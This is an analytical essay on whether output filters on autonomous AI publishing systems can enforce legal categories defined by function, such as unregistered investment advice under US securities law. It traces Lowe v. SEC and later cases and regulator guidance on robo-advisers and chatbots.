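# Can output filters enforce legal categories that are defined by function rather than wording?

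## What is an output filter, and what is a legal category defined by function?

An output filter is software that inspects the text an AI system has written and then passes, blocks or alters it before anyone receives it. Companies put these filters on chatbots to stop abuse, leaks of personal data and discussion of subjects they want to avoid. Some also use them to comply with the law. This is easier when a law specifies wording, such as a fixed warning that a label must carry, because software is good at finding words. A legal category defined by function instead depends on what a message does, which varies with who sends it, to whom, for what pay and in response to what. The standard example comes from US securities law. The publisher of a general financial newsletter needs no licence, but a business that gives investment advice for pay usually has to register with the Securities and Exchange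 Commission (SEC) or a state regulator, even if the same sentence appears in both the newsletter and the advice.

### Systems that publish without an editor

The filter matters most where no person reads the text before it goes out. An autonomous generator is an AI system that writes text and sends or publishes it without a person approving each item. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver signs off consequential actions, while an observer can only read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. A newsletter system whose owner must click "send" on each issue has an approver. If that step is removed, the system becomes an autonomous generator, even though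 its model and tools are unchanged. The paper likewise treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability.

People already run such systems. I am AI's *Hello world*, a post from a weekly newsletter about AI, describes an agent that researches the week's stories, writes at least 1,500 words of opinion, checks its draft against an editorial checklist, publishes to subscribers and then notifies its owner, whose only weekly task is to read the notification. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) covers news publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that also use AI systems to research, write and fact-check. One US outlet, RuntimeWire, published a story about six minutes after its founder entered a conference transcript, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).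 The amount of human review varies between outlets, and when publishing is that fast, review is presumably the slowest remaining step.

### Where the filter sits

In a typical pipeline, a schedule or an incoming message starts the job. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, source material and perhaps the customer's record, and the model writes a draft. The output filter inspects the draft before the system releases it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents, puts the filter last so that it can still stop a bad response from reaching the user after an attack has got through to the agent.

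An output filter can rewrite text as well as pass or block it. The output guard in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) approves clean text, rewrites text with a fault it can repair (such as a leaked private detail or profanity), and blocks the rest, which ends the run.

Filters also differ in how much they receive. An output-only filter receives the generated text without the request, the conversation history or any information about the recipient. An exchange-level filter also receives the request and the earlier conversation. Some products can work either way, such as the model presented in *SingGuard* (2026), which can assess the user's query, the assistant's response or the two together. The choice affects accuracy only slightly for most kinds of harmful content, but it matters much more for investment advice.

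### Three kinds of filter

The oldest kind is the lexical filter, which works on words, phrases or patterns. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one as part of a larger package. Its *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes word filters that block exact matches from a customer's list, and pattern rules for items such as identity numbers. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a very simple machine can decide whether a text contains a banned phrasing, in as many steps as the text has characters. A perfect filter therefore exists for a rule such as "never print these phrases", but a list of banned words takes no account of context.

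A classifier is a trained model that assigns a text to a category. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers build a traditional classifier by collecting thousands of examples, labeling each one safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training the model on the labeled examples. The model is not given the policy, so it has to infer the line from what the unsafe examples have in common. Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run, but developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that older moderation services were not designed for the long, tangled conversations people have with chatbots.

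The newest kind is a language model that receives the written policy along with the text, so an operator can change the rule by editing a document. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way and returns its reasoning with its verdict. This approach suits subtle subjects and cases where labelled examples are scarce. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, and that it is slow and needs a lot of computing. In some domains, OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to select the text that a reasoning model then examines. Even so, in some of its launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing.

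### Misses, wrongful blocks and thresholds

Any filter can go wrong in two directions, and the law treats them very differently.

| | Filter passes it | Filter blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Message in the forbidden category | Miss (false negative) | Correct block |
| Lawful message | Correct release | Wrongful block (false positive) |

Most classifiers return a score, often between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold at which the filter acts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) ran one safety model on social media posts at the model's default threshold of 0.5. It queried the model ten times per post, once for each type of harm, and counted the post as safe only if all ten scores were below 0.5. A threshold can also be the minimum score for approval. Forkast, a news outlet with AI writers, publishes a draft only if an AI editor gives it at least 80 points.

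Lowering a filter's threshold makes it catch more unlawful messages but also block more lawful ones. Suppose a system writes 1,000 messages in a week, of which 20 are unlawful. At one setting, the filter catches 16 of the 20 and also blocks 49 of the 980 lawful ones. Its miss rate is 4 in 20, or 20%, and its wrongful-block rate is 49 in 980, or 5%. About three quarters of the messages it blocks are lawful, even though it blocks only 5% of lawful messages, because lawful messages are so much more common. If the operator lowers the threshold so that the filter blocks on weaker evidence, it might miss only 1 of the 20 unlawful messages but block 196 of the 980 lawful ones.

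Amer and colleagues note that a filter can stop all forbidden text by blocking everything, or avoid stopping any permitted text by passing everything. A claim that a filter "prevents" a type of message therefore means little unless the filter's wrongful-block rate is also given. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that anyone deploying a filter state whether it covers prompts, responses or both, which categories are switched on, what the threshold is and what happens to rejected text.

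### Rules about words and rules about function

Alcohol labels in the United States must carry a statement that begins "GOVERNMENT WARNING". The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Mandatory label information*, supplies the full text, and a label complies by printing it separately from all other information. Some financial rules also prescribe wording. Under a rule of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, anyone presenting a trading advisor's simulated results must include a set warning about the limits of hindsight. The rule's text in the eCFR covers letters, reports and e-mail. According to a CFTC staff letter, the rule "specifies precise language" for the disclaimer, though an industry body's version is also acceptable.

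A lexical filter can check for that caution almost perfectly. The requirement involves slightly more than wording, because something must first recognise that a page shows simulated results, and the caution must be prominent and right beside them. But an operator worried about missing simulated results can print the caution near every performance figure, which takes up only a few extra lines.

The ban on unlicensed investment advice has a different structure. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies its registration duty to "investment advisers", and the U.S. Code defines an investment adviser as anyone whose business is to advise other people, for pay, about what securities are worth or whether to buy or sell them. The person may advise "either directly or through publications or writings". The definition also covers anyone who sells reports about securities, or analyses of them, as a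 regular business.

Read alone, that would cover every financial newspaper in the country, but the Act excludes several groups. Lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers are excluded if their advice is "solely incidental" to their profession. The relevant clause here, the publisher's exclusion, exempts the publisher of any "bona fide newspaper, news magazine or business or financial publication" that is "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that this exclusion protects newsletters that offer no advice tailored to a particular client's needs.

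A single message shows very little of this. The text may show that the subject is securities, but other facts lie outside it: whether anyone paid, whether the sender is in the business, and whether the item went to the public on a regular schedule or to one person who had asked for help. Investment advice is therefore a function-defined category, meaning a legal category whose test depends on effect, relationship or circumstances, so the same words can fall inside or outside it.

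AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* uses "Investment Advice" as the sample name for a topic that its commercial filter can block. The customer describes the topic in up to 200 characters and may add five sample phrases, such as "Should I invest in gold?" The sample definition covers inquiries, guidance or recommendations on managing funds or assets for a return. This defines the category by subject, so it includes both a magazine column on gold and a private letter telling a widow what to do with her gold. AWS also tells customers not to write exceptions into a definition, but the legal category consists of a broad definition and a list of exceptions. None of this is a problem for a bank that wants its chatbot to avoid the subject altogether, but a newsletter about investing cannot use a filter that blocks the subject.

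### One sentence with two uses

Suppose an AI system runs an investment newsletter for paying subscribers. It writes and sends an issue every Monday, and between issues it answers subscribers' messages. Nobody reads the issues or replies before they go out. The system produces this sentence: "A 60/40 mix of a stock index fund and a bond fund suits someone retiring in ten years."

In one case, the sentence appears in Monday's issue, in an article on saving for retirement. Thousands of people receive the issue, including students and retirees. The sentence is commentary for any interested reader, and the publisher's exclusion seems to fit it well.

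In the other case, a 57-year-old subscriber who plans to retire at 67 and keeps all her savings in cash asks what to do with them. The system replies with exactly the same sentence, but "someone retiring in ten years" now refers to her. A paid service has taken the facts she supplied and told her what suits them, which looks much more like the work of an adviser. A lexical filter that looks for "you", "I recommend" or "buy" would find none of them in the sentence.

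An output-only filter receives identical text in both cases, so at any fixed threshold it must treat them alike. It either misses the reply or wrongly blocks the article. Better training cannot help because this is an error floor, the lowest error rate any filter can reach with the information it is given. An exchange-level filter also receives the subscriber's message, so it can tell these two cases apart. It would do worse if the system had looked up her retirement date in her account and sent the sentence unprompted, because nothing in the conversation would distinguish the sentence from the one in the article.

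Amer and colleagues prove theorems about a different difficulty. They treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts and show that, for some such sets, no algorithm can sort every text correctly. The 60/40 sentence cannot be placed in a fixed set, because it is lawful on Monday morning and doubtful on Tuesday afternoon. The practical advice from Amer and colleagues still applies, which is to express a ban on output defined by meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

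For the newsletter, the question has three parts. Can a filter keep everything the system sends within the lawful category? If not, what share of the system's unlawful messages will it miss, given what subscribers actually write and what a determined subscriber might write? And how much lawful text, including the articles people pay for, must it block to keep misses to that level?

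## How do US courts separate an impersonal publication from investment advice?

US courts look mainly at the relationship between the writer and the reader. A publication can recommend particular stocks and still be impersonal if it is open to the public and the publisher does not personally handle any one reader's affairs. The rule comes from *Lowe v. SEC*, a 1985 U.S. Supreme Court decision. All eight participating justices agreed that Christopher Lowe could keep publishing his newsletters, but they split five to three over the reason. Lower courts have since had to apply the decision to websites, email alerts and trading software.

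### A barred adviser and his newsletters

Lowe's advisory company was registered with the SEC from 1974 until 1981. During those years he was convicted of misappropriating a client's funds, stealing from a bank, tampering with evidence to hide a fraud on a client, and advising in New York without registering there. In May 1981 the SEC revoked the company's registration and barred Lowe from working with any investment adviser. He kept publishing newsletters about securities, and a little over a year later the SEC sued, arguing that anyone who sells such newsletters is in the advisory business and must register.

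The main newsletter contained commentary on the stock and bullion markets, reviews of indicators and strategies, and specific recommendations to buy, sell or hold. It had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. Lowe advertised two issues a month but published only eight in the 15 months after the SEC's order, and subscribers complained about this at the trial. The SEC had no evidence that Lowe traded in the securities he wrote about, and it did not claim that anything in the newsletters was false or materially misleading.

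Lowe also advertised a telephone "hotline" that subscribers could call for current information. The trial court let him continue the newsletters but forbade him to give subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. He did not challenge the hotline ban in the Supreme Court, so it stayed in place. Lowe could publish a recommendation to sell gold in a newsletter read by thousands, but he could not give a subscriber the same recommendation by telephone. A subscriber who writes to an AI newsletter about her retirement savings and gets a reply is using something very close to Lowe's hotline.

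Before the case reached the Supreme Court, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit had sided with the SEC. It found no distinction in the Investment Advisers Act between personal and printed advice, and compared Lowe to a disbarred lawyer who wants to keep selling legal advice. Under its ruling, he could still write about interest rates, elections or the likelihood of war, but he could not sell advice about specific securities. A software filter could have applied that rule quite well, since a program can find company names in a text and check whether a recommendation appears beside them, but the Supreme Court rejected the rule.

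### "Bona fide" and "general and regular"

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, accepted that Lowe met the Act's basic definition of an investment adviser because he sold reports about securities as a regular business. The case therefore depended on the two conditions in the publisher's exclusion, neither of which the Act defines.

Stevens looked to the Act's history for their meaning. For the study that led to the law, the SEC had deliberately left out firms that advised only through publications sent to subscribers. In the 1940 hearings, as the Supreme Court recounted, a witness for the investment counsel profession called its work "tailor-made" and said it depended on frequent personal contact with each client. The SEC's own counsel gave the senators a report from Illinois warning that freedom of the press might rule out regulating services that worked only through publications.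 Stevens also noted that the Act repeatedly refers to "clients" and not to "subscribers". He concluded that Congress had wanted to regulate personal advice and had taken care not to license the press.

Justice Stevens read "bona fide" as "genuine" and held that it describes the publication, not the publisher, so Lowe's criminal record was irrelevant. A genuine publication contains disinterested commentary rather than material from a "tout", who promotes a security for his own benefit. Lowe's newsletters qualified as bona fide because their publishers did nothing but publish, nobody suggested that the contents were false or promoted Lowe's own holdings, and the newsletters were not personal communications presented as a periodical.

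Lowe's newsletters easily met the "general" requirement because anyone could subscribe. The "regular" requirement was harder to meet because he had missed most of his advertised issues. Stevens held that the newsletters were regular "in the sense important to the securities market", because nothing indicated that Lowe had timed them to market activity or to events that might affect the securities industry. The requirement therefore depends more on why a publisher releases an issue at a particular time than on whether he keeps to a schedule.

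Under footnote 51, the exclusion does not protect occasional bulletins prompted by "episodic market activity", advertising that promotes individual securities, lists of stocks "that are sure to go up" sold to individual buyers, or publications that accompany a personalised investment service. Two of these exceptions could apply to an autonomous generator. A message triggered by a sharp fall in a share price resembles an episodic bulletin more than a Monday issue does. And if the system's private replies amount to a personalised service, the SEC could argue that the Monday issue is part of that service and loses its protection too. I would not expect a court to accept that argument automatically, because Lowe's newsletters kept their protection even though he also offered a hotline.

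Footnote 53 bears most directly on filters. Since 1977 the SEC had applied the exclusion only to publications that were "not primarily a vehicle for distributing investment advice", judging them by their content, advertising, readership and other factors. The majority called this focus on content a "dramatic departure" from the objective criteria in the Act. Any business or financial publication is eligible, however much investment advice it contains, if it is genuine and has a general and regular circulation. An output-only filter could have applied the SEC's test at least roughly, but the majority rejected that test.

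### The person-to-person test

Under Stevens's test, publications are "at least presumptively" within the exclusion as long as communications between publisher and subscribers "remain entirely impersonal" and do not develop into the "fiduciary, person-to-person relationships" typical of advisers and their clients. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests first. The majority reasoned that the Act was meant to prevent fraud, deception and overreaching, and that these dangers arise in personal communications but not in the same way in publications on open sale.

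In footnote 57 of Lowe v. SEC, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the SEC had not shown that Lowe had authority over subscribers' money, that subscribers had delegated decisions about their portfolios to him, or that he had individual, investment-related interactions with them. The newsletter would not contain such facts, so a court would look for them in account agreements, trading permissions and records of calls or letters.

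In footnote 59, the majority acknowledged a gap in the test. The SEC had argued that a real adviser might regularly send the same untailored newsletter to several clients, and that this is a normal way of practising. The majority declined to address the point because Lowe's case did not raise it. Untailored text is therefore not certain to be safe when the sender already has an advisory relationship with the recipients. The absence of personal detail in such a text is relevant, but a filter could not settle the matter on that basis alone.

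### Justice White's objections and his constitutional test

Justice Byron White, joined by Chief Justice Burger and Justice Rehnquist, thought the majority had misread the Act. Its definition of an investment adviser expressly includes people who advise "through publications or writings", and he saw no purpose for those words if the exclusion covered nearly all publications. The SEC's practice supported him. Of the roughly 750 persons and firms that registered in the Act's first year, 165 told the agency they sold only uniform publications.

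White was scathing about the regularity requirement, writing that under the majority's reading "good intentions are enough" to satisfy it, as they are for law reviews. He also accused the majority of relying on content after criticising the SEC for doing so, since whether commentary is disinterested depends partly on its content. His practical objection was stronger. To find out whether a newsletter is disinterested, the SEC would have to compare its recommendations with the publisher's holdings, but the Act gives the agency no power to make a publisher disclose them unless it already knows the publisher is an adviser.

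White was concerned about scalping, in which a publisher buys a stock, recommends it to subscribers and sells once their buying has pushed up the price. In 1963 the Supreme Court had allowed the SEC to use the Act against a newsletter publisher who did this, and White thought *Lowe* effectively overruled that decision. The majority answered that mail-fraud law and the SEC's general antifraud rule could still be used against scalpers. Scalping is hard for any filter to detect because "This company is undervalued" is the same sentence whether its author owns no shares or bought some yesterday and plans to sell tomorrow.

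White had found that Lowe was an adviser, so he had to decide whether the First Amendment allowed the government to stop Lowe from publishing. Governments can license professions whose members work mainly by talking, such as law, but they cannot license speech or the press. White distinguished the two by whether the speaker has a personal relationship with a client. Someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand", and purports to exercise judgment for that client in light of the client's needs and circumstances, is practising a profession, and the speech is incidental to the practice. Where that relationship is missing, and the speaker is not exercising judgment for anyone "with whose circumstances he is directly acquainted", a licensing rule becomes a restriction on speaking or publishing.

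The ban on Lowe's newsletters failed this test. It covered honest advice as well as fraudulent advice, and White thought it too broad to survive even under the weaker protection that commercial speech receives. He would still have let the SEC apply its antifraud and reporting rules to publishers. White and the majority draw nearly the same line between publishing and advising, but White's wording is easier to apply to software. A program that loads a subscriber's age, savings and retirement date before writing to her is, in a practical sense, acquainted with her circumstances, whether or not any of those facts appear in what it writes.

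### What the Supreme Court has since said about professional speech

White's explanation depends on treating a professional's speech as incidental to professional conduct, and the Supreme Court has become less willing to do that. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, the Court refused to recognise "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. It went further in *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026). Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. State law forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them offer acceptance and support. The lower courts had upheld the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech incidentally.

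Eight justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles only speaks, and that calling her speech a treatment does not turn it into conduct. Because the law allowed one point of view and forbade another, the lower courts should have applied much more demanding review. The majority also narrowed the category of speech incidental to conduct to speech restricted because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct, and expressive conduct restricted for reasons unrelated to its message. Speech does not fall into this category merely because the law restricting it deals mostly with conduct.

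An unregistered investment adviser could base an argument on this. An adviser, or a chatbot, that only talks and never handles anyone's money is rather like Chiles, and the Investment Advisers Act applies to it because of what it talks about. The majority in *Chiles* did not mention White's concurrence. Only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson did, quoting in her dissent his statement that the power to regulate professions "is not lost" when practising one involves speech.

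The argument seems unlikely to succeed. The duty to register does not depend on an adviser's opinions, so optimists and pessimists about gold both have to register. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law which restricted content without favouring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". The majority observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with practitioners' qualifications, and it distinguished this from dictating what practitioners may think. Registering advisers is much closer to traditional licensing than Colorado's law was.

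Commentators are nevertheless unsure how far the decision reaches. A critic on SCOTUSblog asked whether states can now effectively regulate any professional speech, giving the example of a law that forbids therapists to advise suicide. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts effects beyond conversion therapy, on other laws about medical practice. NetChoice, an advocacy group for internet companies, argues that legislatures can no longer bar AI systems from making certain recommendations by calling the restriction a rule about business conduct. This is a lobbyist's reading, and no court needed to consider it in *Chiles*, which concerned a human therapist.

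*Chiles* makes little difference to publishers. The majority in *Lowe* interpreted the text of a statute and expressly declined to decide the constitutional question, so the publisher's exclusion does not depend on how courts classify professional speech. *Chiles* could help only people who give personal advice without registering, and relying on it to run such a service would be a considerable risk.

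### Chat rooms and automatic trades

*SEC v. Park* (2000) concerned whether the exclusion applied to a website. Yun Soo Oh Park sold stock picks to thousands of members through his site, a chat room and email. According to Judge Victor Marrero's account in *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha, Inc* (2024), the SEC alleged that Park's advice could move prices and that he exploited this. It alleged that he posted false performance results, told members that his company was buying stocks it already owned or was selling, and accepted stock or other payment from a company to promote its shares.

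A federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the SEC's case against Park. It held that advice is not in "general and regular" circulation when its publisher times it to market activity, even if he publishes daily. The SEC had alleged that Park sent out tips sporadically through each day to inflate prices or trade his own shares at a profit. The court assumed these allegations were true and did not decide whether they were. Under its reasoning, Park's trading records, the hours at which he posted and the payments he received would matter as evidence. Someone reading only the posts would have seen confident tips on individual stocks, which Lowe's newsletters also contained. The chat room and email also mattered because they let members ask about their own investments, and footnote 57 of *Lowe* treats such individual contact as significant.

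Six years later the SEC settled a case against Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher that had added automatic trading. Its premium services sent subscribers trading instructions when Weiss claimed to see an opportunity. The company also evaluated questionnaires from prospective subscribers to help them choose a service, and had representatives available to answer questions. Subscribers who wanted automatic trading could have Weiss send its instructions straight to their brokers, who carried them out without further approval.

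The SEC concluded that the publisher's exclusion did not cover the auto-trading programme. According to Marrero's summary of the order, Weiss had communicated personally with subscribers about investment advice, unlike a typical newsletter, and in effect had discretion to buy and sell for them. A settled order carries less weight than a contested judgment, but the reasoning follows footnote 57 closely. The programme is also another example of identical words having different legal results. "Buy 100 shares at the open" is a recommendation when it goes to a subscriber who can ignore it, but when it goes to a broker with standing permission to act on it, the publisher is in practice managing the subscriber's account. A filter could distinguish the two only with information about where the message was going and what would happen when it arrived.

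### Customised alerts at Seeking Alpha

*Lingley v. Seeking Alpha* (2024) involves the services closest to what an AI publisher might want to offer. Seeking Alpha runs an investment website with more than 200,000 paying subscribers. Subscribers get articles by independent authors, collected ratings from Wall Street analysts, and the site's own grades for thousands of securities, such as "Strong Buy" or "Hold". They can link their brokerage accounts or type in their holdings to get email alerts when ratings change on stocks they own. They also get warnings when one of those stocks is at high risk of performing badly, and can screen for stocks that match criteria they choose.

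Two subscribers sued in federal court in Manhattan, seeking to represent everyone who had paid. They argued that Seeking Alpha was an unregistered adviser, that its contracts were void and that it owed subscribers refunds. The claims rested on state law, but both sides agreed that the court should read it in harmony with the federal Act. Judge Marrero dismissed the complaint in August 2024.

The subscribers argued, reasonably, that Seeking Alpha fell outside the exclusion because it sent out news and changed ratings whenever the market moved. *Lowe* seems to deny the exclusion to publications timed to market activity. Marrero replied that they were reading phrases from *Lowe* "hyperliterally", and held that those phrases, in context, were aimed at dishonest tipsters. He reasoned that a publication is regular in the ordinary sense of the word if readers can rely on it to respond to breaking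 news, and that a stricter rule would deprive virtually every modern financial news organisation of the exclusion. He distinguished *Park* because nobody accused Seeking Alpha of manipulating prices.

This reading makes commercial sense, but it makes the regularity requirement largely redundant. If timing matters only when the publisher is also dishonest, the "bona fide" requirement already covers the problem. Another court could read footnote 51 more literally, so the question remains unsettled for an operator whose system publishes whenever a price moves.

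Marrero held that linked portfolios "merely allow the subscriber to filter generally available content", and in his view filtering impersonal material does not make it personal. Any subscriber could find a particular rating or sign up for the same alerts. The plaintiffs had not alleged that any article, rating, recommendation or warning "was created specifically for Plaintiffs and delivered only to them".

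A filter that looks for suspicious words can get this distinction wrong. A warning that "a stock in your portfolio is at high risk" addresses the reader and mentions her holdings, but on Marrero's reasoning it is a notice about a rating that every subscriber can look up. A filter that searched for "your portfolio" would block this lawful message. It would pass the 60/40 sentence, which mentions nobody's holdings but can be personal advice when it answers one subscriber's question.

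Seeking Alpha's ratings existed before a subscriber's portfolio determined which ones she saw. A language model can write a new paragraph for each subscriber at almost no cost. If it rewrites a public rating around one subscriber's holdings, the resulting text is made for her and goes to nobody else. On the facts that Marrero emphasised, such a service would be in a weaker position than Seeking Alpha, even if every underlying rating was public.

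The ruling is only one trial judge's decision on a complaint, made before either side had to produce evidence. In this private suit, the subscribers had to allege facts that took Seeking Alpha outside the exclusion. Marrero also described the contents as factual information and general market commentary, although a "Strong Buy" grade reads more like a recommendation. This mismatch probably did not affect the result, since Lowe's newsletters also made specific recommendations.

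Lawyers who advise publishers have cautiously welcomed the decision. Greenberg Traurig's *No Need for Seeking Alpha to Seek Registration* finds "some comfort" in it for financial news and analysis sites. Katten's *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha* advises operators of auto-trading platforms, index providers and sellers of model portfolios to remain vigilant. It quotes SEC official Dalia Blass, who said in 2018 that some index providers had moved away from "what we might think of as publishers".

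The subscribers had permission to amend their complaint, as Bloomberg Law's *Seeking Alpha Wins Dismissal of Investment Adviser Claims* (2024) reported, and 30 days to do so. It is unclear whether they amended it or appealed. In March 2026, Law360's case page, *Lingley et al v. Seeking Alpha Inc*, showed no coverage after the dismissal. This suggests the case ended there, but a news service does not report every filing.

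### Trading signals under commodities law

A separate statute, the Commodity Exchange Act, governs futures trading and requires a "commodity trading advisor" to register with the CFTC. Like the securities statute, it excludes publishers, but only if their trading advice is solely incidental to their business. A newsletter devoted to futures can hardly meet that condition. *Lowe*'s reading of the securities statute therefore does not exempt it, and courts have had to address the constitutional question that White answered in his concurrence.

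In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), publishers of books, newsletters, websites and software about futures trading challenged the requirement that they register. They had no personal contact with customers about the customers' trading and did not trade for them. A federal court in Washington applied White's test, found no personal relationship between professional and client, and held that requiring these publishers to register violated the First Amendment. In 2000, the CFTC adopted a rule that exempts advisers from registration if they neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor advice to particular clients. Commodities law now draws roughly the same distinction as *Lowe*, based on the Constitution and an agency rule.

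In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit ruled against a company that sold Recurrence, a program that took in currency futures prices and told the user when to buy and sell. The signals were impersonal, since any two customers with the same prices would get the same instructions. But the company told customers to follow every signal and not to use their own judgment. The court held that the company was a commodity trading advisor, and that the First Amendment did not prevent the CFTC from requiring it to register for selling the program in that form. It reasoned that signals customers were supposed to obey mechanically worked more like commands to a machine than like ideas for a reader to consider.

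*Vartuli* is consistent with *Taucher*, but it means that uniform output is not always protected speech. The difference was how the seller expected people to use the output. The company's marketing and instructions showed this, whereas the signal itself might have been one word long. Weiss Research faced a similar problem under the securities statute because its auto-trading subscribers also made no decision between the instruction and the trade.

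### Where the evidence lies

Stevens did not number the elements of the exclusion or say how many must fail before a publisher becomes an adviser. The table lists the facts that the courts and the SEC have relied on. The final column concerns a single outgoing message.

| Element | Evidence that decides it | Is the evidence in the text of a message? |
|---|---|---|
| The item belongs to a newspaper, magazine, or business or financial publication | Its subject, its format and the place where it appears | Partly. The subject is visible, but a private reply can copy the format of an article. |
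| The commentary is disinterested | The publisher's holdings, trades and payments from companies it covers | No. A message can contain a disclosure, but cannot show that the disclosure is complete. |
| The contents are not false or misleading | Market data, company records and the publisher's actual results | Partly. The claim is in the text, and the facts that test it are usually elsewhere. |
| The publication is not part of a personalised investment service | The publisher's other products, contracts and dealings with readers | No. |
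| Circulation is general | Subscription terms, the distribution list and whether others can get the same item | No. "Dear readers" can head a message to one person. |
| Circulation is regular and not timed to exploit the market | Publication logs, what triggered each item, and the publisher's own trades | Rarely. A message may mention a market event without showing why the system sent it. |
| The communication is impersonal | The request, the customer data used in writing and any version sent to others | Sometimes. Personal details can reveal tailoring, but their absence does not rule it out. |
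| There are no individual interactions about investments | Emails, chat records, calls and questionnaires | Seldom. An exchange-level filter receives the current conversation but not contacts through other channels. |
| The publisher has no authority over readers' money or trades | Account agreements, broker permissions and automatic links to trading systems | No. An instruction reads the same whether a person or a broker's computer receives it. |

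## Where do financial regulators put robo-advisers and chatbots?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all treat a business as giving advice when its software advises particular clients about investments, just as they would if a person did. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are harder to classify, because they can produce the same advice as a licensed service although nobody built them for it. The UK regulator currently treats them as outside its remit. A newsletter whose system answers subscribers' questions about investing can rely little on that position, because its operator built the system for that subject.

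### Services that accept they give advice

A robo-adviser is a regulated service that gives investment advice through software, usually based on an online questionnaire. US robo-advisers register as advisers rather than relying on the publisher's exclusion that protected Christopher Lowe's newsletters. The SEC (2017) described them as registered advisers that use algorithms to serve clients online, "with often limited human interaction". In February 2017 the agency's Division of Investment Management issued guidance on how they could meet their duties. According to *SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the guidance recognises that robo-advisers are fiduciaries, so they owe clients the same loyalty and care as human advisers. Another law firm's summary, Dechert's *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on “Robo-Advisers”* (2017), presents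 the contents as suggested practices, so a company can find other ways to comply with the Investment Advisers Act.

The staff first addressed disclosure. They suggested that a robo-adviser tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, what assumptions it relies on, when a person might override it and how much human help is available. They also warned against overstating the service, for example by implying that a company has looked at a client's whole financial position when it considers only the answers to its questionnaire.

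The second subject was the questionnaire, which is many robo-advisers' only source of information about the client. A human adviser can ask what a client meant, but some questionnaires the staff had seen did not allow extra context or follow-up questions. The staff suggested that companies consider whether the questions gather enough information to support suitable advice, whether clients can understand them, and whether the software detects contradictory answers. If a client says she cannot afford any loss and then picks the riskiest portfolio, the program could alert her or refer her answers to an employee.

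The third subject was the compliance programme, the written policies that every registered adviser must have. For a robo-adviser, the staff thought these should cover testing the algorithm before and after launch, supervising outside suppliers of code, and protecting clients' data.

Very little of this concerns the wording of outgoing messages. An output filter could block a recommendation that lacks a required disclosure, but checking whether the recommended portfolio suits the client would also require her questionnaire answers, and the filter would still miss anything the questionnaire didn't cover. This limitation is acceptable for a robo-adviser because the filter is only one control in a licensed business. Filtering is harder for an unlicensed newsletter, which needs the filter to prevent it from giving any personal advice.

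The SEC came closer to defining automated advice in 2024, when it amended its rule on internet advisers. Small advisers in the US generally register with a state, but a 2002 exemption lets those that work through a website register with the SEC regardless of size. Under the amended rule, these advisers must always have a working interactive website or app that gives digital advice to more than one client, and they can no longer advise a handful of clients by other means. The SEC defined digital advice as advice that the site's "software-based models, algorithms, or applications" generate from personal information each client supplies through the site.

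The rule determines which regulator registers an adviser, not who is an adviser, but it is still a useful description of what the SEC has in mind. The reply to the 57-year-old subscriber who kept her savings in cash fits the description well, because software generated it from the circumstances she typed into the service. The Monday issue does not fit, because no subscriber's information went into it.

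### General-purpose chatbots under US law

The 2017 guidance and the 2024 rule both deal with businesses that set out to advise. Neither settles whether the company behind a general-purpose chatbot is an investment adviser. That depends on the Act's definition, particularly on whether the company is "in the business" of advising about securities.

A 1987 SEC release, written with financial planners and pension consultants in mind, says that a person is in the business of giving investment advice if they hold themselves out as someone who gives it, take a clearly definable charge for it, or give specific investment advice on anything other than "rare, isolated and non-periodic instances". A chatbot company can avoid the first two criteria by not marketing its product as an adviser and by charging one price for everything. The third is harder to avoid, because if people regularly ask the chatbot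 which shares to buy and it regularly answers, those answers are not rare or isolated.

The company could reply that it sells a tool for generating text and that the user chooses to apply it to investing. It is unclear whether a court would accept this. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when advisers and brokers use predictive technology with investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would have applied only to firms that were already registered or required to register, so it would not have answered the question about chatbots.

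### When a broker's message becomes a recommendation

US brokerage firms have had a similar problem since they moved online. Brokers had to make sure any investment they recommended was suitable for the customer, but they had no such duty if the customer chose it unaided. Once brokers began offering research pages, stock screens and email alerts, they needed to know which of these counted as recommendations. The predecessor of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees brokerage firms, answered this question in 2001 in Notice to Members 01-23.

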